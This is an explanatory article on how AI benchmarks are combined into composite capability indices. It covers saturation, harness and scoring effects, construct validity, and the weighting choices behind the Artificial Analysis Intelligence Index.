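# Combining AI benchmarks into general measures of capability

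## What are benchmarks, suites and capability indices?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models, track progress and, increasingly, support claims about what a model can do in general. No single benchmark can support such a general claim, because each tests one kind of task and so, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes, gives only a narrow picture of what AI can do. Evaluators therefore run many benchmarks and often combine the results into one number. That number's usefulness to a forecaster, a company or a government depends on how evaluators built it, starting with the individual questions.

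### From one question to one number

The smallest unit is the item, a single question or task. An item can be a multiple-choice question about chemistry or a job that takes a model many steps, such as repairing a fault in a large program. A benchmark is a collection of items of one kind. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, has 12,257 multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub, and each project's own tests check whether the model's repair works. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats such different benchmarks alike, as a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and the model's result on that item in each cell. A model's benchmark score is usually the average of its row.

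A suite is a collection of benchmarks that evaluators run and report together. It is modular if they can add or remove a benchmark without rebuilding the rest. For example, HELM Capabilities is a suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Its results for OpenAI's GPT-4o list scores on five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and a sixth entry called "Mean score". The database described in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) labels this entry as an aggregation and excludes it from leaderboards and averages that span many benchmarks, because including it would count the same answers twice.

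That mean is a simple composite index, one number that evaluators compute from a model's scores on several benchmarks. Two better-known indices are the Intelligence Index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a "general capability" scale. Terminology varies across the field. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for what most people call a benchmark and "testing run" for a set of them.

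An invented example shows the arithmetic. Three models take three benchmarks, and each score is the percentage of items that the model got right.

| Model | Arithmetic | Science questions | Programming tasks | Composite index (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 70 | 20 | 62 |
| B | 95 | 50 | 41 | 62 |
| C | 97 | 82 | 55 | 78 |

The arithmetic benchmark is saturated, meaning that all three models score so high that it no longer separates them. It adds about 32 points to every model's average and barely affects their order. The average also puts A and B level, although A is far better at science and B completes twice as many programming tasks, which matters to anyone choosing a model for programming.

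If nobody had run model A on the programming tasks, its average over the other two benchmarks would be 83, which would put it ahead of C even though C beats A on every test. Gaps like this are common in real data. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding new problems, has results for 72 models, but its table is only 88.8% full because the older models were tested on an earlier, smaller set of problems.

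### Scores and capabilities

A capability is what a model is able to do. Evaluators observe it only indirectly, through scores. Each score records how a model performed with a particular prompt, set of tools, budget and scoring rule, so changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

The tools come from the harness (some researchers call it a "scaffold"), the software around a model that also gives it instructions and controls how much of the earlier conversation it sees. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming product. This suggests that a published score reflects both the model and the harness, even when the leaderboard lists only the model.

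It is hard to tell how much of such a gap comes from the harness, because scores also vary between runs of the same setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, and repeated runs to measure this variation. No harness led consistently. On the larger of their two sets of programming tasks, where they tested four of the models, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The larger differences depended on the model. With one model, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, and with another it scored 14 points above one of them on a set of 45 hard tasks. So a gain of two or three points from a new harness may well be noise, and a large gain with one model may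 not carry over to another.

Changing the harness can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks match across harnesses, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce research results, and only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58, but the contrast is a good reason to test a model in several harnesses before attributing the result to the model itself.

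A model's score also depends on how much "reasoning" text it may produce before answering, and many models have a setting for this. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five such settings. Its Intelligence Index score rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, which used 11 times as many tokens (chunks of text about the size of a short word). This 8-point rise was larger than the 5-point spread among the five leading models in the same announcement, which scored from 61 to 66, each at a high or maximum setting.

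The scoring rule can matter more than all of these. Anthropic's safety filters stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering many questions about biology and cybersecurity, so testers had to decide how to score refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report on the episode, gives two results from the testing company Vals AI for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When an older Anthropic model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, the score was 93.18%, in second place. When refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, in 94th place. Both scores are accurate, but the first measures Fable 5 with the older model as a backup, while the second measures what a user gets from Fable 5 alone. Neither isolates how much science Fable 5 knows. The effect can be smaller. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that the same choice moved the later Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench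 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 85.02% to 79.03%.

A model may score low because of a poor prompt or a refusal, even when it has the capability. Evaluators try to address this through elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level they want to measure. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt on the same items used for the final score will end up with a prompt that suits those items and perhaps no others. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and says evaluators should tune on some items and report results on others.

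High scores can also mislead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items were taken from a popular programming-tutorial site. Its rankings barely change between runs, and it passes every internal check. But the top models are the ones whose training data included the site, so their scores measure memory for particular solutions.

### Construct validity

That coding benchmark lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The "construct" is the hidden property the test is meant to measure, such as coding ability, reasoning or, in a driving test, the ability to drive.

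A theory test can be a good measure of whether someone knows the traffic rules, but it may not measure how safely they drive. When the United Kingdom introduced its theory test in 1997, new drivers' attitudes and behaviour improved somewhat but their crash risk did not fall, according to a study summarized by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. Crash risk did fall slightly after Britain added a hazard perception test, in which candidates watch moving traffic scenes and respond to developing dangers. In *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions*, Crundall, Van Loon and colleagues (2021) gave both kinds of question to 60 learners and 60 experienced drivers. The two groups did about equally well on theory, but the hazard questions distinguished them. The researchers suggest this is partly because the learners had been preparing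 for the theory test. Preparation for the test is also a problem for AI benchmarks.

A stronger check is to compare scores with the outcome that matters. *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton) found that drivers in Queensland, Australia, who fell below a pass mark on a hazard test were 25% more likely to crash while driving in the following year, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. The margin of error is wide, from 6% to 48%. Still, this is evidence about safe driving, which marking the theory paper more precisely could not provide.

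AI evaluation has the same gap between what a test records and what people conclude from it. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. Such a claim involves two inferences, first from the benchmark's questions to other questions like them, and then from questions of that kind to mathematical reasoning. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, deals with the first. It separates "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions, and shows that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.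 More questions and better statistics help with the first inference but not the second.

Benchmark designers have often skipped that step. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and a little under half came with no justification or evidence of construct validity. Benchmark names are also a poor guide to what the benchmarks measure. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct, models' rankings on two reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely than their rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed as strongly across labels as within them. In some cases, rankings agreed more closely between benchmarks that shared a format,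 such as the way of scoring answers, than between benchmarks that shared a concept. The labels may be wrong, or one broad ability may drive performance on all the benchmarks, and the correlations alone are compatible with either explanation.

### Two statistical tools

Researchers who want to get from scores to capabilities rely mainly on two methods, both older than modern AI.

Item response theory (IRT) treats each answer as depending on both the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty, and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Because it estimates difficulty, IRT can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests have enough models in common. In the invented table, it could account for model A not having taken the hardest benchmark.

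Factor analysis is a way to account for correlations between test scores with a small number of unobserved variables, called factors. For example, if models that do well on science questions also tend to do well at programming, one factor might underlie both results. A factor on which all or nearly all the tests depend is called a general factor. The method comes from the study of human mental abilities, and Kearns (2026) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* how social scientists have adapted it to AI benchmarks.

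### Three meanings of "holistic"

People who want a holistic measure of AI may want broad coverage, a single underlying quantity or a full profile of abilities. A suite can provide one of these without the others.

Broad coverage means that the suite samples widely from the tasks people care about. The invented suite has very poor coverage because it includes nothing on law, images or any language other than English. Statistics cannot fix this, so experts have to use their judgement to set out what the whole domain contains and check the items against it. Stanford AIMS Lab says AI evaluators frequently skip this step. An average over a broad suite can be useful without any theory of intelligence behind it, just as a price index is useful even though bread and train tickets have no common essence.

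A much stronger claim is that the benchmarks all imperfectly measure one thing, general capability, as several thermometers measure one temperature. Stanford AIMS Lab adopts a strict standard from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, which requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Correlated scores don't prove this, even when the statistical fit is perfect, because two separate but related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability with some specialized skills on top. An intervention would be stronger evidence, such as changing a model's training and seeing which scores move together.

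Some people would rather have a profile, which gives each ability its own score, than a single number. In the invented table, a profile would show A's strength in science and B's strength in programming, while the average shows a tie. But the scores in a profile have to measure different things. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores always rise and fall together, listing them separately is no more informative than averaging them.

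The same result can therefore count for one goal and against another. If a hundred benchmarks ranked all models in nearly the same order, that would favour a single quantity and make a detailed profile hard to justify, but it would not show how the models do on tasks that none of the hundred includes. A model that excelled at mathematics but failed at simple visual puzzles would be hard to summarise with a single quantity, which would make a profile useful. Adding a benchmark in a neglected language would improve coverage whatever the scores were.

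## Why are benchmark suites growing, and why are their parts interchangeable?

The first widely used suites tested language skills, and models quickly surpassed human scores on them. In 2018 most language systems could do only one kind of task. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward systems that carried knowledge from one task to another. It combined nine tests of English sentence understanding, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is positive, and ranked systems by their average score. By July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4, above the 87.1 that researchers estimated for non-expert humans.

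In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six from about 30 proposals. They looked for tasks that were too hard for existing systems but that most college-educated English speakers could do. They aimed for a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general-purpose language understanding. About a year later, systems performed at roughly human level on SuperGLUE too.

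In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that the suites tested too little of the material in models' training data. Models had by then trained on all of Wikipedia and many books and websites, but the tests barely covered subjects like medicine, law and physics. Their new test, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing and an estimated 89.8% for experts. MMLU outlasted GLUE, but by 2024 researchers had introduced the harder MMLU-Pro because, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), earlier tests had become too easy for leading models.

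BIG-bench, from 2022, was much broader. Hundreds of researchers contributed more than 200 tasks that they believed were beyond the models of the time. It is hard to say how fast it saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 benchmarks but left out BIG-bench because it lacked up-to-date results, which suggests that few people still run the full suite. BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of harder tasks from BIG-bench, was still unsaturated in the paper's data.

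Stanford's HELM, also from 2022, began with a plan of what a suite ought to cover. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* lays out possible combinations of task, subject area and language, then selects 16 core combinations and seven categories of metric, so readers can see what the selection leaves out. HELM's designers called it a "living benchmark" and expected its parts to change, so it has no single date of saturation. Newer suites are not always bigger, and the later HELM Capabilities has only five benchmarks.

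### Where the growth is

The number of available benchmarks has grown much faster than the number inside any one index. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes Inspect, a free harness, and helped to create Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks that run on it. The collection began in May 2024 with a handful of examples. It had more than 70 benchmarks by July 2025 (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*) and more than 120 by May 2026 (Inspect Evals, *About the Register*). Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers had published since 2022.

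These counts somewhat exaggerate the variety. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of benchmarks for Inspect, has two entries for SWE-bench Verified, because different groups adapted it to different formats. FeatureBench, a set of programming tasks, has four entries, two of them for a shortened version.

Epoch AI's general index has hardly grown. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* announced it with "nearly 40" benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* describes an early version with 39 benchmarks and 1,123 results from 147 models. The index has since reached 41 benchmarks.

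Indices for single domains have multiplied. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of its general index for maths and software engineering. These reuse the general index's estimates of how hard each benchmark is, then recalculate each model's capability from the benchmarks in that domain alone, so a model might score 160 for maths and 155 overall. The cyber version also adds benchmarks from outside the general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check Anthropic's claim that its Mythos Preview model was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

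In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index for organizations choosing a model for security work. Its three benchmarks test how well a model finds flaws in source code, and two also test how well it repairs them. The company also has a six-part Decision Index for models that choose from fixed options, such as which team should handle a customer's complaint.

### How much does saturation explain?

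Saturation is the usual explanation for new benchmarks, and there is good evidence that it is common. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure it consistently. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best model on each benchmark and divided it by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. Calling the result R, they defined a saturation index as

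S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation. These 29 no longer separate the leading models, but those models have not necessarily mastered the tasks, because S measures only the gap and can be high even when they all do badly.

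The figure also depends on how the researchers treated large benchmarks. To stop a few huge ones from dominating, they replaced the number of items with its square root. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88% on a benchmark with 10,000 items. The method treats it as having 100 items, which gives a standard error of about 4.4 points and an S of about 0.8, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items, the standard error is about 0.44 points, so the 2-point gap is clearly real and S is practically zero.

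When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although most of those that moved went to a neighbouring band. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their comparisons of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other are therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated. The same formula also weakens their finding that benchmarks with more items resist saturation better, because more items lower S even if the gap between models stays the same.

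Many benchmarks have a short working life. Of those less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, meaning that they failed to separate leading models, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included the benchmarks' other properties, age and size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation.

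Saturation can explain why evaluators replace benchmarks, but replacing them one for one wouldn't make suites grow. Some evaluators also have a reason to keep old benchmarks. Epoch AI, for example, added older ones to its index because a wider range of difficulty gives more precise estimates.

### Broader models, leaked questions and customers

Models now do many more kinds of work. This explains the growth of benchmark suites better than saturation does, because many of the added benchmarks test new kinds of task. UK AISI's catalogue includes 100 computer-aided design tasks, 63 tasks in which a model investigates faults using a system's logs and performance data, and freelance programming jobs from Upwork. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) classes four of the twelve best-covered benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional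 work or tasks that require software tools. A new kind of task does not necessarily require a new ability, and scores on the economic and academic benchmarks were strongly correlated. But a company that wants a model for office work still has reason to look at scores on office tasks.

Contamination, when test questions end up in a model's training data, creates a need for new benchmarks even when scores are far from the maximum. Many benchmarks carry this risk from the start because they reuse existing material. Graduate students collected MMLU's questions from freely available websites, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reports that 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed reuse existing benchmarks or exams. Some designers respond by continually adding new questions, as LiveCodeBench does, or by rewriting old ones. One version of SWE-bench Pro blocks access to GitHub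 and hides each project's later history so that a model can't look up the actual fix.

Other benchmarks keep their questions private. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but they had only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Saturation is also a poor test for contamination. If only some models have trained on the answers, the scores may spread out, making the benchmark look unsaturated. Keeping questions private can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay saturation.

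Demand from governments has directly produced benchmarks. UK AISI paid for the development and upkeep of Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact, which runs the collection, lists UK AISI and its US counterpart among the users in its funding proposal, *Inspect Evals*. There is less evidence that demand from buyers has produced benchmarks. Zhu writes that leaderboard rankings inform what organizations buy and what regulators examine, but gives no purchasing data. The Cyber Index, however, is openly aimed at buyers and shows each model's cost per task beside its score. Two software companies, Collinear AI and Vercel, contributed private benchmarks to it.

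### What a shared harness makes cheap

Without a shared harness, each benchmark comes with its own code for loading questions, calling a model and marking answers. An evaluator with twenty benchmarks has to keep twenty such programs working. The research group EleutherAI released a harness for many language benchmarks in 2021, and Inspect now does the same for a wider range of tasks, including some where a model uses tools. Once a benchmark runs on a harness, trying it on another model takes little extra work.

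Converting a published benchmark is still laborious. Abbas and colleagues organized volunteers into groups of five to ten engineers, each of which worked for five weeks under a project manager. A volunteer wrote a plan for converting a benchmark, had it reviewed, wrote the code, and checked it with a partner. The team then ran leading models on part of the benchmark and investigated any result more than 5% away from the published one. These mismatches were fairly common, because the benchmarks' creators often had not published details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

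Shared harnesses have helped suites grow, but have moved some of the work from users to maintainers. Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 to keep Inspect Evals running while it looked for longer-term funding.

### How the parts fit together

An evaluator can swap one benchmark for another only if both have the same interface to the harness. In Inspect, each benchmark is a "task", which bundles the items, the procedure for attempting them and the rule for scoring the answers, so the same basic command can run a chemistry quiz or a programming job. Harbor is another shared format, for tasks in which a model works inside an isolated computer environment. Android Bench, a benchmark for Android development, moved to Harbor in July 2026, according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026).

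Converting a benchmark can change its results. When developers moved RExBench, which asks models to extend published AI research, into Harbor, they ran the same model on two tasks, three times in each version. On one task, the model succeeded in all three Harbor runs but only two of the three original runs. With so few runs, the difference may be chance, but it is a reason to treat a converted benchmark as a new version until someone checks it more thoroughly.

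The scores need a common format too. GLUE had tasks with two metrics, so its designers averaged the two before adding the task to the overall score. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and accepts only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1. This excludes WebDev Arena, where models earn chess-style ratings from head-to-head comparisons. The Decision Index converts five of its six parts into a "Decision Score" from 0 to 100, which rewards a correct answer more if the model gave it a high probability. The index's designers can add another benchmark that fits this format without a new scoring method.

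A name alone does not identify a benchmark precisely. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI comparison of four popular benchmark libraries, which used different prompts and temperatures for GPQA Diamond. One model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on these settings. A useful version number therefore has to cover the questions, settings and code. Artificial Analysis gives separate version numbers to the Decision Index and to some of its parts, and Epoch AI has said it plans to link each run to the exact version of the code that produced it.

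The last piece is a registry, a list that tells users where to find each benchmark and how to run it. Inspect Evals originally kept all its benchmarks in one software package. As the package grew, benchmarks needed conflicting versions of other software, and changing one could break another. Since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept new benchmarks in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points there. Inspect Evals has four requirements for listing:

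- The benchmark must use Inspect.
- It must mark its tasks in the standard way, so that Inspect can find them.
- It must include a standard file that describes the package and the software it needs.
- It must fix the version of any outside data or other material it uses.

None of these requirements covers the quality of the questions. Most quality checks now provide information to users instead of blocking a listing, which makes contributing much easier but leaves more of the judgement to whoever picks the benchmarks.

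The parts are interchangeable only in the sense that a shared format lets a law exam replace a programming test. The format doesn't make the two tests equally important or show how to weight them. SuperGLUE gave every task the same weight because it had no "fair criterion" for choosing weights.

### Do more tests add information?

One objection to large suites is that most of their items are redundant. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) tested this on six popular benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), using results from more than 5,000 models on 28,632 items. They removed items that nearly every model got right, cut each benchmark to 350 items, and used item response theory to find the ones that best distinguished models at different levels of ability. This left 858 items, about 3% of the original set.

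These 858 items were enough to reconstruct a model's score on each full benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and its average across all six with an error of 0.58 points. Careful selection helped, but even random samples of 200 items or fewer per benchmark usually gave errors below 3 points. Estimating an ordinary open model's scores on those six benchmarks therefore takes only a small fraction of the questions.

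The result is much less informative about the strongest models, because a shortened test has the same ceiling as the original. Epoch AI's data show that in March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems. In August 2025 GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scored 91% on the competition problems but 27% on FrontierMath, which is harder. No selection of GSM8K questions could have measured the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 well, because GPT-4 had already got nearly all of them right. *metabench* therefore gives a strong reason not to add more questions of the same difficulty, but little reason not to add harder ones.

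Hard questions are scarce because experts have to write them and check the answers. The shortage affects specialist fields too. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that models are solving a growing share of established hacking tests, which makes it harder to judge the strongest models. Irregular has responded by testing models on real systems.

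*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* explores whether evaluators could learn more from old questions instead. The researchers took questions that three leading models had all answered correctly and collected transcripts of correct solutions from those and other models. An AI judge compared the transcripts in pairs for signs of greater capability, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each newer model was as good as the average older one.

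But the method was unreliable in maths and science, where it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025. This is a serious weakness because evaluators most need a good estimate when a new kind of model appears. For now, transcripts can only supplement hard tests, not replace them.

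### The cost of running everything

Large suites are expensive to run. HELM's core set had about 65,000 examples, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), and every new model had to go through them. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often need repeated runs. Abbas and colleagues decide how many by first running a model ten times on 100 items, which adds 1,000 attempts before the real test. When volunteers could not afford to check a converted benchmark in full, they used a random sample, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the items. The researchers acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. Different organizations also pay to produce the same results. A shared database of trusted results could reduce this duplication.

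Tasks that take a model many steps cost more to run, so designers often use fewer of them. The Cyber Index uses 131 of the 920 tasks in one of its source datasets, and FeatureBench has a cheaper version with 30 tasks instead of 200. Using fewer tasks makes scores less precise. If a model succeeds on half the tasks, the standard error of its score is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 tasks and about 9 with 30, so the short version can easily miss a real difference between two strong models.

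Cost is probably also one reason so many results are missing. When Zhu captured the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, it listed 548 model configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

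## What does an average over many benchmarks mean?

The simplest way to turn a model's benchmark scores into one number is a weighted average. Evaluators multiply each score by a weight, the benchmark's share of the total, and add up the results. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index works this way. The result depends on which benchmarks are included, how much weight each one gets, and how the evaluator converts different kinds of scores to one scale. Artificial Analysis changed all three during 2026, so its index is a useful example of how much each choice matters.

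### What the Intelligence Index contains

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index on 27 October. It averages nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category has a quarter of the weight. In the table, a "private" benchmark is one whose questions or answers are not public.

| Category | Benchmark | What models do | Weight | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of files | 15% | Yes |
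| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Jobs that span several simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source programs | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on the command line | 15% | No |
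| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics questions | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% | No |

Saturation explains many of the changes that led to this list. Version 4, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and a set of competition maths problems. According to VentureBeat, leading models had saturated these tests, and the replacements were meant to resemble paid work. Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond in September because both were saturated.

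Version 5 removed three more benchmarks: GDPval-AA (professional work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version. The announcement gives no separate reasons for the three removals. But all three had public questions, and together they made up 25% of the weight in version 4.3, so removing them freed weight for private tests.

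The private share of the index has risen from 20% to 60% since June. When it reached 40% in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that private tests make it harder for AI companies to game the results, for example by training on the questions. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors. The company partly makes up for this by publishing samples. For AA-Omniscience, it chose a public subset on which models score about the same as on the private questions.

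### How a 3-point gap became a 12-point gap

Version 5 widened the widely watched gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives Anthropic's model a score of 58, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model from the Chinese company Moonshot 55. On version 5, Opus 5.5 again scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

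Kimi also fell behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led it by 57 to 46 on version 5 of the index. Two days before that version came out, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi had passed Astra on the index.

The models didn't change, so the whole 9-point increase in the gap came from the choice of tests. But Opus 5.5 really did do much better on the new tests, and four benchmarks account for almost all of its 12-point lead. Most of the scores below come from Artificial Analysis. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

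| Benchmark | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Difference | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 34 | 25 | 15% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 37 | 31 | 10% | 3.10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 25.5 | 20.5 | 15% | 3.08 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61 | 45 | 16 | 10% | 1.60 |

These add up to about 11.5 of the 12 points. On the other half of the index, the two models scored nearly the same overall, and Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

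The switch to private questions may explain part of the wider gap, if Kimi's earlier scores relied on familiarity with public ones. 杨 links the gap to this switch and to the greater weight on practical tasks. But the switch can't be the main reason, because the two benchmarks that contributed most, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, are public. They account for nearly 7 points of the gap, and the two private ones for fewer than 5. Terminal-Bench-Science was so new, however, that developers had had little time to prepare for it, so it has some of the advantages of a private test.

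The new tests also seem to spread scores out more in general. GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest reasoning settings were 10 points apart on version 4.3 and 20 points apart on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference grew from 20 points to 29. Each comparison involves a single model, so differences in training data can't explain the increase. If the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi grew in the same proportion, it would have gone from 3 points to about 4 to 6. The rest of the version 5 gap would reflect tasks on which Kimi is particularly weak. This is only a rough estimate, because extra reasoning may help more on some kinds of task than on others.

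The size of the gap also depends on what counts as open. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights when version 5 came out. The best models people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, each scored 32, 26 points behind Opus 5.5. Estimates of how many months open models lag behind closed ones depend on the same choices.

An earlier revision had a similar effect. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 60, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52. In June, the same models scored 55, 43 and 44 on version 4.1. GPT-5.5's lead over the better of the two open models grew from 6 points to 11, and DeepSeek V4 Pro moved ahead of Kimi K2.6.

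Smaller updates change scores less. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed only the version of one benchmark and the AI models that grade some of the answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the original gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi.

Scores from different versions therefore don't belong on the same graph. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and 51 on version 4.3 in September, which would look like a sharp decline to anyone who missed the change of version. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of model designs lists the index version and date with every score. Older models need new tests after each revision, so the gallery has gaps. Six days after version 5 came out, only 15 of its 110 entries had a version 5 total.

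### What does a weight assert?

The weights in an average determine how large a gain on one benchmark makes up for a loss on another. In version 5, Terminal-Bench-Science has three times the weight of AutomationBench-AA, so a model can lose 3 points on office automation, gain 1 point on scientific research tasks and keep the same total. Anyone who uses the total to choose a model is treating those two changes as equal in value.

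The relative weights of individual questions are more surprising. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so each one adds about 0.21 points to the index. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, and each correct answer adds about 0.003 points for accuracy. Completing one research task therefore counts as much as answering 64 factual questions correctly. That may be reasonable, since the task is much harder, but no experiment could show that 64 is the right number, because the right number depends on what someone wants the model for.

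Equal weights are a value judgement too. Giving science and knowledge work 25% each implies that a point in one is worth a point in the other, which is untrue for most research laboratories and accountancy firms. The judgement can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis gave its category for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) 25% of the weight in January, 34% in June and 30% in September. In October it renamed the category, moved GDP.pdf into it and returned its weight to 25%.

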